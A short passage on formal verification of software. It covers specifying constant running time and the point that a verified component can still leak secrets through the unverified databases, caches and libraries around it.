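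Users could add a requirement that the running time not depend on n, if their proof system can express it. The proof system also has to cover the code around the verified part. *The Specification Spectrum* points out that a proved component still has to work with unverified databases, caches and libraries, any of which may reveal what the component keeps secret.
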